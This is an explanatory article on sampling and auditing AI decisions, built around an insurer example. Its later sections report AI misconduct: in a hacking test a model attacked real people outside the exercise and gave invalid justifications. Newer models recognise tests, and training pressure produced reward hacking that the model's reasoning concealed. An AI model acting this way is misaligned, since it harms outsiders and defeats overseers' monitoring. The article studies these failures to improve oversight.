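Here *μ*(*b*) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort improves detection, and *c*′(*e*) is how much that effort burdens the reviewer. The AI's error rate *p* does not appear. If the insurer plants errors in 5% of reviews, a bonus of about $143 for each one corrected makes checking worthwhile. The expected cost is $5 per review, however accurate the AI becomes.

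The evidence that this works comes from theory and simulation. Yin and colleagues used survey and protein data to simulate reviewers who behave exactly as the model assumes. Their method reached the same precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. Real reviewers may not know the AI's error rate, and many check carefully because it is their job. The model also leaves out false alarms. If a claim can only be paid or refused, a reviewer who reversed every decision would collect every bonus. The insurer would also need to plant correct decisions and deduct money when a reviewer marks one as wrong.

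### When there is no settled right answer

When experts disagree about what a good output is, *s* and *f* have no clear meaning. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) studies one such task, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Human experts matched them an estimated 77% of the time, based on the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person whose preference set the label.

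That 77% measures agreement on the clearest cases. Before discussion or filtering, a researcher's preference matched another researcher's 53% of the time, about the same as a coin flip. Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only among strongly confident judgments, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Dropping the doubtful cases is reasonable when building a test for AI models, but an organisation that did this when measuring its own error rate would leave out the outputs most likely to cause trouble.

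If each pair has a right answer, the agreement rate shows roughly how reliable the experts are. Two people who are each right with probability *a*, independently, agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 77% then means that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% means about 62%. If the labels are right 87% of the time, correcting the model's 60% with the Rogan–Gladen formula, as with the insurer's reported error rate, gives a true accuracy of about 64%. If there is no right answer, these calculations don't apply, and the 60% only measures how well the model predicts certain researchers' preferences.

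The reasons for disagreement suggest that both situations occur. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to unfamiliarity with earlier work. More careful review could fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which later experiments might settle. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, which more checking will not resolve.

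The definition of an error can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which the same AI judge checked the same 100 clinical notes under two definitions and reported error rates of 35.2% and 9.1%. It also cites a study in which ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether an AI judge's warnings were genuine. In a case like the second, having a senior reviewer re-examine every reported error would not be reliable, because the result would depend on which reviewer was chosen.

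For work like this, an error rate is the share of outputs that certain reviewers would reject under a certain written standard, so an organisation should publish the rate with the standard and a description of the reviewers. It can also count clear and disputed errors separately. Suppose three senior people independently examine every decision that the insurer's reviewers flag. They might all reject four of the 1,500 decisions and split on another six. The insurer would then report 0.27% clear errors and 0.40% disputed ones, before correcting for errors the reviewers missed. With only one senior reviewer, the rate could be between 0.27% and 0.67%, depending on the person.

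## Acting on what the sample shows

Reviewers can correct a wrong decision as soon as they find it, but the error is also evidence about thousands of decisions nobody has read. Auditors follow a fixed sequence of steps to go from the errors in a sample to a decision about the whole population.

### From an error to a decision

In the insurer's sample of 320 smaller claims, reviewers find one error, a $400 claim that the AI overpaid by $100. They correct the payment. Under the FRC's sampling standard, they must then investigate the cause and project the error to the population. The projected error is $31,250, and the Stringer calculation gives an upper limit of about $430,000.

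Correcting the $100 lowers the projected error only to $31,150, because the rest is in claims nobody has reviewed. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* therefore has auditors count their best estimate of the total error, not just the errors they have identified.

Monetary unit sampling has its own projection formula. For other samples, the firms that the FRC studied use one of two methods. Suppose the insurer draws 1,000 of the smaller claims at random, and they total $420,000 and contain $1,600 of error. The *ratio method* applies the error per dollar to the whole $40 million, which gives about $152,000. The *difference method* applies the average error of $1.60 per claim to all 99,500 claims, which gives about $159,000.

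The insurer then compares its results with the working limit of $375,000. If the upper limit were below $375,000, the insurer could accept the month. If the projection alone were above $375,000, the sample would not be a reasonable basis for a conclusion about the population, according to the FRC's standard. The insurer's result falls between these two cases because its projection is one-twelfth of the working limit but its upper limit is above $375,000.

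The standard doesn't require an upper limit, so some auditors might accept this month. But under the standard, the risk may be unacceptable if the projected error exceeds what the auditor expected when choosing the sample size. The insurer expected no errors when it planned its 320 reviews.

An auditor with an unsatisfactory result can extend the testing or ask management to investigate. Extending the sample weakens the guarantee unless the insurer planned for it or uses a method that allows repeated looks. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) covers the second option. Management examines the whole class of transactions, finds the cause and actual amount of error, and makes the corrections. The auditor must then test again to see whether errors remain.

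ACCA's *Evaluation of misstatements*, guidance from an accountancy body, says it is not normally appropriate to ask management to correct the projected amount, because that amount is an extrapolation. The insurer could not recover $31,250 without knowing which customers it had overpaid.

Auditors also recheck materiality before they judge the remaining errors, because they often set it from a forecast. If the month's claims had come to $40 million instead of the expected $50 million, the insurer's 1% materiality would be $400,000, and its working limit would fall to $300,000.

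### Why an error is almost never a one-off

The insurer could pass the month at once by calling the overpayment a one-off. Without it, the sample has no errors and the upper limit is $375,000, which just meets the working limit.

The FRC's standard allows an auditor to treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances. The auditor must establish with a high degree of certainty that the error is not representative, through additional testing that shows the rest of the population is unaffected. An uncorrected one-off error still counts toward the total error.

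Auditors have often been less strict. Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, examined audit files from three large firms and found that auditors often did not project the errors in their samples. The reason they recorded most often was that the error was immaterial, which they should have judged only after projecting it. They also tended not to project errors they believed were confined to one part of the accounts. Practice may have improved since. Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, studied 160 later samples at one large firm and found that its auditors evaluated errors better and followed the standards more closely than earlier research had reported.

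Whether auditors should ever set aside unusual errors is disputed. *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts* (Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, 2004) describes an argument against doing so by Burgstahler and Jiambalvo, who compared errors to red balls in an urn of black ones. Suppose an auditor draws several red balls and one red cube. The cube looks unique, but the urn may also contain red cones and discs. They argued that every accounting error is likewise unique in some way.

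The insurer's random sample of 1,500 decisions had six errors, which projects to 400 errors for the month. If the reviewers call one of the six unique, the estimate falls to about 335. If they find something unique about each one, it falls to six.

Wheeler and colleagues replied that leaving out unusual errors can make an estimate more accurate, because the estimate then varies less from sample to sample. They showed this for a population with very few unusual errors. But an auditor usually can't tell from the sample that unusual errors are so rare, and may still approve bad accounts even if the estimate is more accurate on average.

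Hendriks and colleagues calculated that risk for a problem posed by the Netherlands Court of Audit. In their example, 5% of an account is wrong, the limit is 4%, and the auditor samples about 120 items from an account made up of equal divisions. When a sampled item is wrong, the auditor examines its whole division, counts the actual error there, and treats the other divisions as if their sample had contained no errors. The chance of wrongly approving the account should be at most 5%, but it is 9% with ten divisions and 59% with 17.

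In a more extreme example, the auditor treats every error as unique, so each belongs to its own tiny division. The auditor then almost always approves the account, even when 11% of it is wrong.

The risk rises because the account can now pass in two ways. The sample may contain no errors, or the auditor may find errors and treat them as confined to small divisions. The remaining divisions look clean partly because the auditor has removed the ones where errors turned up.

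### Tracing an error to its cause

An AI team can log the prompt, model version and source documents behind every output, which gives it an advantage over most auditors. Suppose the team finds in its log that the AI made the $100 overpayment three days after someone edited its prompt, and that the edit changed how it applies deductibles. The FRC gives a similar example from accounting, in which an error that arises from an assumption a company has applied widely is evidence that other errors may exist.

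The insurer should first check the explanation by running the claim several times with each version of the prompt. If the error appears only with the new version, the insurer can search for every claim that might have the same problem. Suppose the search returns 2,400 claims. Ordinary software recalculates their deductibles and finds that the AI overpaid 200 of them, by $60,000 in total.

Correcting these overpayments lowers the upper limit from $430,000 to $370,000, which is below the working limit. If the search had found only $2,000 of overpayments, the upper limit would be $428,000 and the month would still fail. In either case, the month would have passed if the first error had been treated as a one-off.

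The insurer has to sample again after the correction, because the explanation may be incomplete or the fix may have caused new errors. Rechecking the original 320 claims would not help much, since reviewers have already read and corrected them. If a fresh random sample of 59 of the 2,400 claims contained no errors, the insurer could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 2,400 are still wrong. If the insurer had regenerated the whole month's decisions, it would need a full new sample.

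Errors with a common feature may also be intentional, and the FRC warns auditors in its standard to consider fraud. In the insurer's case, customers may have learned which wording gets a claim paid.

Many AI errors will have no identifiable cause. A model may misread a clause once and read it correctly on the next ten attempts. The same kind of error can happen in any other claim, so the insurer should project it to the full set of claims, even if it looks like a one-off.

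### Rejecting whole batches

Factories have long used a different rule, by which an inspector decides what to do with each batch without estimating its error rate. Dodge and Romig, two Bell System engineers, set out the approach in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) and published tables for it in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). The standards body ASTM still maintains a standard for this type of plan (ASTM, 2023).

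The inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than the allowed number of defects. Otherwise the inspector checks every remaining item and corrects all the defects. Bad batches therefore get a full inspection, which limits the average error in outgoing work, however bad the incoming work is.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Let *N* be the size of the batch, *n* the size of the sample, and *p* the share of outputs that are wrong. If the plan allows no errors, a batch passes with probability *P* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A batch that passes still has about *p*(*N* − *n*) errors among its unread outputs, while a rejected batch ends up with none. As NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* explains, the average outgoing error rate is then

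$$AOQ = \frac{P\,p\,(N-n)}{N}$$

and the average number of reviews per batch is *n* + (1 − *P*)(*N* − *n*).

When *p* is small, little error comes in. When *p* is large, almost every batch fails and gets a full review. The outgoing rate is highest in between, at *p* = 1/(*n* + 1), where about 37% of batches pass. This maximum, the *average outgoing quality limit*, is approximately

$$0.368\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

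Suppose the insurer divides the month's decisions into ten batches of 10,000 and accepts a batch only if 299 random reviews find no errors. The limit is then about 0.12%.

| AI's true error rate | Batches rejected | Average error rate after review | Reviews per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.009% | 5,800 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.072% | 28,000 |
| 0.33% | 63% | 0.119% | 64,000 |
| 0.39% | 69% | 0.118% | 70,000 |
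| 1% | 95% | 0.048% | 95,000 |
| 3% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% | 100,000 |

At the insurer's true rate of 0.39%, the plan would cut the month's wrong decisions from 390 to about 118 on average. But it would take about 70,000 reviews, nearly four years of work for the current staff. The samples alone would take 2,990 reviews, about twice what the staff can do in a month.

The 0.12% is a long-run average over all batches. A batch that passes at the insurer's error rate contains about 39 wrong decisions. In about one month in six, five or more of the ten batches pass by chance, and at least 195 wrong decisions go out. Dodge and Romig published separate tables for buyers who need protection on each batch.

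If every batch has the same error rate, the plan corrects errors no more efficiently than random review, since the insurer reads 70% of the decisions and removes 70% of the errors. It works much better when errors are concentrated. Suppose one batch contains 381 of the 390 wrong decisions and the other nine contain one each. The bad batch would almost certainly fail, and about 15,300 reviews would leave only nine errors on average. The insurer should therefore put decisions from different models or prompts in separate batches, as Dodge and Romig advise against mixing products made under different conditions.

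They also warn that sampling probably won't be worthwhile when the usual error rate is too high for the chosen plan. The insurer's usual error rate is more than three times its outgoing limit. Raising that limit to 0.75%, the insurer's working limit for errors of average size, would greatly reduce the reviews needed. By their formula, the insurer could then review 328 decisions per batch and allow four errors. It would reject about 1% of batches and need about 4,250 reviews a month, still nearly three times what its staff can do.

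Treating the whole month as one batch would lower the average to about 850 reviews, with a sample of 682 and eight errors allowed. But if that batch failed, staff would have to read the other 99,000 decisions. A plan gives no guarantee unless the organisation can fully review any batch that fails.

The limit also assumes that inspectors catch every defect. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, the average share of decisions still wrong after review, at the insurer's error rate, rises from 0.118% to about 0.23%. That share also no longer has a fixed limit, because 30% of the errors in rejected batches remain. If the AI got 5% of decisions wrong, about 1.5% would still be wrong after a full review.

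Dodge and Romig reported that the cost of rejected batches led manufacturers to find and remove the causes of defects, so the long-run outgoing defect rate rarely exceeded half the limit. The insurer would get this benefit only if the team that runs the AI also paid for the reviews.

### Regenerating a rejected batch

An AI can redo 10,000 decisions far more cheaply than people can read them, so the insurer may prefer to change the prompt and regenerate a rejected batch. If it sends out the new decisions without sampling them, it loses the guarantee, which depends on rejected batches ending up with no errors. A regenerated batch may be as bad as the original, or worse. If the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong and the new prompt doesn't help, the insurer regenerates nearly every batch and 5% of the decisions it sends out are still wrong.

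Sampling the new batches restores a limit on the error rate only if the insurer also restricts the number of attempts. If it keeps regenerating a batch until one version passes, one eventually will. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. About 1% of the decisions that go out are still wrong.

The insurer could instead allow one regeneration, draw a fresh sample of 299, and have people read the whole batch if that sample also contains an error. The average outgoing error rate then stays below about 0.20%, whatever the error rates of the old and new versions, provided reviewers catch every error in what they read.

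The number of reviews depends on whether the change fixed the cause. The month takes about 7,000 reviews if the change lowers the error rate from 0.39% to 0.01%, and about 51,000 if it makes no difference.

The insurer has to hold a batch back until it passes. Otherwise, rejecting it means recalling letters and payments that customers have already received. Regenerating a rejected batch also replaces its correct decisions, so the insurer should save both versions and compare them.

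### What to write down

Another person should be able to repeat the insurer's reasoning and disagree with it at a specific point. For the sample of 320 claims, the record might look like this:

| What to record | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 99,500 claims of up to $10,000, totaling $40 million, checked against the list of claims received, with model and prompt versions |
| Limits | Materiality of $500,000 and a working limit of $375,000, with who set them and when |
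| Credit for other checks | None |
| Selection | 320 random draws weighted by value, with the random seed, the software and a saved copy of the list |
| Reviews | All 320 verdicts, with the reviewers' names, the definition of an error and the reviewers' measured detection rate |
| Errors | One overpayment of $100, its cause, and the search that found and corrected $60,000 |
| Result | Projection of $31,250, and an upper limit of $430,000 before the corrections and $370,000 after |
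| Decision | Accept if the fresh sample supports the correction, with the name of the person responsible |

The *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random selection. Anyone with the seed, the software and the list can draw the same 320 claims again. Someone outside the AI team should choose the seed after the list is final. Otherwise, a person who knew of a few wrong decisions could try different seeds until the sample left those decisions out. The record should also include any sample the insurer drew and abandoned.

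The FRC requires auditors to record the amount below which they treat errors as clearly trivial. They must also record every larger error, whether it was corrected, and why they concluded that the uncorrected errors are or are not material. If management refuses to correct an error, the auditor must find out why and take the reason into account. The insurer should likewise keep a record of any finding it later reclassified as correct, along with the reason.

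Each month's record doesn't need to include every detail about the AI tools. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) requires audit firms to document their use of AI tools in the file for each audit, but lets them keep some information about a tool's development and operation centrally. The insurer could also keep tests of its checker centrally, as long as each month's record identifies the version used and the test results that justified any credit.

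## Errors that a sample will probably miss

A month's outputs can pass every test described so far and still include the insurer's worst mistakes. Random samples work well for measuring errors that are fairly common and occur whether or not anyone is looking. They will usually miss an error that occurs only ten times a month, and they can mislead when errors are clustered or someone hides them.

### Rare and severe errors

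Suppose ten of the month's 390 wrong decisions are disastrous, because the AI refused to pay for urgent treatment that the policy covers. A random review of 1,500 decisions leaves out any particular one with probability 98.5%, so the chance that it includes at least one of the ten is

$$1-\frac{\binom{99{,}990}{1{,}500}}{\binom{100{,}000}{1{,}500}} \approx 1-0.985^{10} \approx 14\%$$

A 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten disastrous errors takes about 25,900 reviews, or 17 months of staff time, and reviewers would still read only two or three of the ten on average. Finding no disastrous errors in 1,500 reviews is weak evidence that they are rare, because the 95% upper limit on their rate is still 0.2%, or 200 disastrous decisions a month. Giving these errors a heavy severity weight would not help find them, because the weight only affects how much an error counts once someone has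 found it.

If ordinary and disastrous errors come from the same weakness, such as misreading exclusions, it is reasonable to use the rate of ordinary errors, which 1,500 reviews can measure, to estimate the rate of disastrous ones. If about one error in 40 is disastrous, an AI that makes half as many errors should make half as many disastrous ones. But the insurer can't check the ratio with a sample this small, and a new model might make fewer errors overall and more of the disastrous ones.

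The insurer doesn't have to give every decision the same chance of review. Suppose eight of the ten disastrous decisions are among 600 refusals of urgent treatment. The claims for these treatments average $3,000, and all are below $10,000. The insurer has 680 spare reviews, which is enough to cover all 600 refusals. The table assumes that each reviewer finds 70% of errors.

| Response | Disastrous decisions that remain, out of ten | Monthly cost |
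|---|---|---|
| Review 1,500 decisions at random | 9.9 | 1,500 reviews |
| Review 25,900 decisions at random | 8.2 | 25,900 reviews |
| Review all 600 urgent refusals | 4.4 | 600 reviews |
| Have two people review each of the 600 independently | 2.7 | 1,200 reviews |
| Prevent the AI from refusing urgent treatment | 2 | $1.8 million in payments not owed |
| Pay at once and reclaim what the policy doesn't cover | 2 | $600,000, if the insurer recovers two thirds |

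Prevention doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing anything, but here it would also block 592 correct refusals. Making the action reversible is a compromise. A customer can contest a wrong demand for repayment, but can't go back and have the operation in time. A second reviewer is better value for this insurer. Reviewing each refusal twice would take 520 more reviews than it has left, but at about $40 each, the extra reviews would cost far less than either kind of payment. None of these measures applies to the two disastrous decisions outside the class.

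Preventing harm is easier when the AI doesn't need the dangerous ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Someone who read 11 of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 95% chance of picking at least one of the nine, but by then the model would already have acted. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

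When people can't list the dangerous outputs in advance, software can search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, where a fourth incident was later found. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

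A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four incidents. Still, the search doesn't show that there were only four. Its designers already knew about those incidents, and even in a blind test, finding all four would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. The first scan also left out some relevant transcripts, which no detection rate would reveal.

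### Errors with a shared cause

AI agents often do many pieces of work in one session, and a mistake early on can spoil the rest. Suppose the insurer's AI decides claims ten at a time, with the earlier ones still in view. Reviewing whole sessions is convenient, but ten decisions from one session are weaker evidence than ten from different sessions. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

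$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of outputs reviewed per session, and *ρ* is the correlation between outputs in the same session, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always either all correct or all wrong. For the insurer, a *ρ* of 0.3 means that if one decision in a session is wrong, each of the others has about a 30% chance of being wrong too.

If reviewers read 30 sessions of ten decisions each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 decisions count as about 81 independent reviews. If the reviewers find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3.6%, compared with 1% for 300 decisions drawn at random from the whole month.

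The insurer will seldom know *ρ*, because estimating it takes many sessions that contain errors. It can avoid needing *ρ* by treating the session as the sampling unit. Thirty sessions without an error put the upper limit on the share of sessions with any error at 9.5%. If all sessions are equally long, 9.5% is also an upper limit on the share of wrong decisions.

Reading several outputs from one session can still be the best use of time. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a session and two more for each decision, they can cover the following in 20 hours.

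| Decisions read per session | Sessions | Decisions | Equivalent independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 91 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 81 |

The best number of decisions to review per session is √((*s*/*t*) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*), where *s* is the time needed to understand the session and *t* is the time needed to review each decision. Here it is about five. If the decisions need no shared background, as with most insurance claims, one per session is best.

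A shared cause is less of a problem for a sample drawn at random from all outputs. In the earlier example, the AI misread a rule on deductibles and overpaid 3,000 customers, or 3% of the month's decisions. A random sample of 100 decisions, which takes about two days to review, has a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors, however they are arranged. But if the errors filled 300 of the month's 10,000 sessions, reviewing ten random sessions in full would also take 100 reviews and have only a 26% chance of finding one.

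Finding one such error can be enough, because the insurer can trace its cause and search for the other 2,999. So a fault that affects thousands of decisions is much easier to find than one that affects 30 customers, which 1,500 random reviews would miss nearly two times out of three.

### How auditors treat fraud

Auditors separate fraud from error by intent. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. The standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

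The standard says that auditors are more likely to miss a material fraud than a material mistake, and that tests which work for mistakes may not work for fraud. The risk is highest when managers are involved, because they can often alter the records or override the controls. Auditors must treat every fraud risk they identify as significant, the highest risk class in the FRC's study. They must also test entries made at the end of the reporting period, because fraudulent entries are often made then. The insurer's closest equivalent to these entries is probably a manual change to the AI's decisions just before the month closes.

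Finding a fraud has wider consequences than finding a mistake, because the auditor has to reconsider whether earlier evidence and management's statements are reliable, especially if people may have colluded. Even a small fraud can be material because of who committed it.

Suppose an employee and a garage owner submit false repair claims to the insurer. They know that reviewers read every claim above $10,000, so they submit 40 claims of $9,900 each. These total $396,000, which is over the working limit of $375,000, and the full review of large claims finds none of them.

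The random sample does better, with a 96% chance of selecting at least one false claim in 320 draws weighted by value. But the reviewer then has to recognise it, and a false claim with good paperwork looks like a real one. If reviewers recognise only one in ten, the chance of finding the fraud falls to 27%. Making up the difference with the same kind of review would take many more reviews. The standard suggests evidence from third parties or several independent sources, and here a call to the car's owner might show whether the claim is real.

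People who know an auditor's usual tests can more easily hide things from the auditor, so the standard requires auditors to be somewhat unpredictable in what they test, when they test it and how much they test. It suggests testing accounts too small to be material, changing the sampling method, visiting sites unannounced and using software to look for anomalies in a whole population. The IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* lists unpredictability among the requirements that the revision strengthened.

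### Random checks on someone who adapts

Game theorists study this problem as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks a party that has a reason to break the rules. Ordinary statistical tests assume that the test doesn't affect the data, but in the games that Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey in *Inspection games*, the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it did. The applications they list include arms control, environmental surveillance and auditing, for example in insurance.

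In a simple version, a garage gains *g* if it inflates a bill and nobody notices, and loses *L* if the insurer catches it. If *c* is the chance of being caught, honesty pays when *cL* is at least (1 − *c*)*g*, or

$$c \ge \frac{g}{g+L}$$

Suppose a garage gains $400 by inflating a bill and loses $20,000 in future work if it is caught. The insurer then has to catch about 2% of inflated bills to make cheating unprofitable on average. If it reviews 1.5% of claims at random and its reviewers spot 70% of the inflated bills they see, it catches only 1.05%, so cheating still pays. If the garage stood to lose $40,000 instead, the same reviews would make cheating unprofitable. So a small random sample can deter cheating even though it misses most of it, as long as the loss from being caught is large enough.

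The insurer also gains by announcing its review rate and committing to it. Without a commitment, an insurer that expects honest bills is tempted to skip the reviews, and the garage knows this. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) argue in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side will comply when the inspector announces its procedures in advance. The insurer can publish the rate but must keep secret which claims it will review.

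It helps to hide past checks as well. Suppose a garage can cheat at most once over two days, and the insurer can check it on only one of them. The garage wins one point if it cheats unchecked, loses one if caught and gets nothing if honest. If the garage can see whether the insurer has already checked, the insurer should check on the first day a third of the time, and the garage still wins a third of a point on average. If the garage can't see this, the insurer can check on either day with equal probability, and the garage wins nothing on average.

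*Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) shows that in games with more rounds, if an inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the person being inspected acts legally as long as inspections remain. So if an insurer finishes its 1,500 monthly reviews by the 20th, anyone who knows this can cheat for the rest of the month without being reviewed. The insurer would do better to give every decision its own small chance of review throughout the month.

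### When an AI can tell that it is being tested

These games assume a party that weighs gains against losses, as garages do. An AI that misreads an exclusion isn't trying to avoid a review, so the threat of one won't deter it. Keeping the selection secret can still matter, because a sample represents the rest only if the AI can't tell which outputs people will read. Suppose an AI gets 1% of decisions wrong normally and 0.1% wrong when it expects a review, and that it recognises 80% of the decisions under review. Reviewers would then find errors in about 0.28% of the sample, however large it was.

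AISI faced this difficulty when it studied the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to attack people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

But newer Claude models also noted much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently say whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising such tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

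The insurer's monthly sample is safer from this problem than a staged test. If the insurer samples live decisions after they are final, the AI can't change a decision in response to its selection for review. The AI's instructions should not mention which claims people review. The insurer should not assume that pre-launch test results will hold in live work. If the AI does much better in tests than in the live sample, the insurer should rely on the live sample.

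Random selection doesn't help when the output misleads the reviewer. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the target was part of the simulation. The paper identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported that claim. It adds that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to excuse its actions. The insurer's reviewers should therefore check a decision against the claim file and the policy before they read the AI's explanation.

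Asking the AI isn't a substitute either. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even though it answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm real people.

### Using review results in training

An organisation that pays for thousands of reviews will want to train its AI on them, but evidence from Google suggests some caution. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The report looked for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

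During the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it had improved. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

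Google's run was a small experiment on written reasoning and did not involve reviewers' verdicts on finished work. Training on those verdicts could similarly remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave or even encourage the ones they don't, but this is an inference from Google's result.

This could mislead the insurer even if the AI conceals nothing. In the earlier example, reviewers find 95% of the easy errors, which make up 60% of the total, but only 10% of the hard ones. If training removes 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, the true number of errors falls from 390 to about 187, but the share that reviewers find drops from 61% to 31%. An insurer that still corrects its figures with the old 61% would estimate about 96 errors, about half the true number.

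Refusing to train on known mistakes would make the measurement cleaner, but it would hurt customers, who are now spared 203 errors. The insurer could instead train on the errors from its targeted reviews and keep the random sample out of training, so that the AI doesn't learn the particular cases used to measure it. This doesn't protect against errors that all its reviewers overlook. To account for those, the insurer needs a few much more thorough reviews by people whose verdicts never enter training, and it needs to remeasure its reviewers' detection rate after each round of training.
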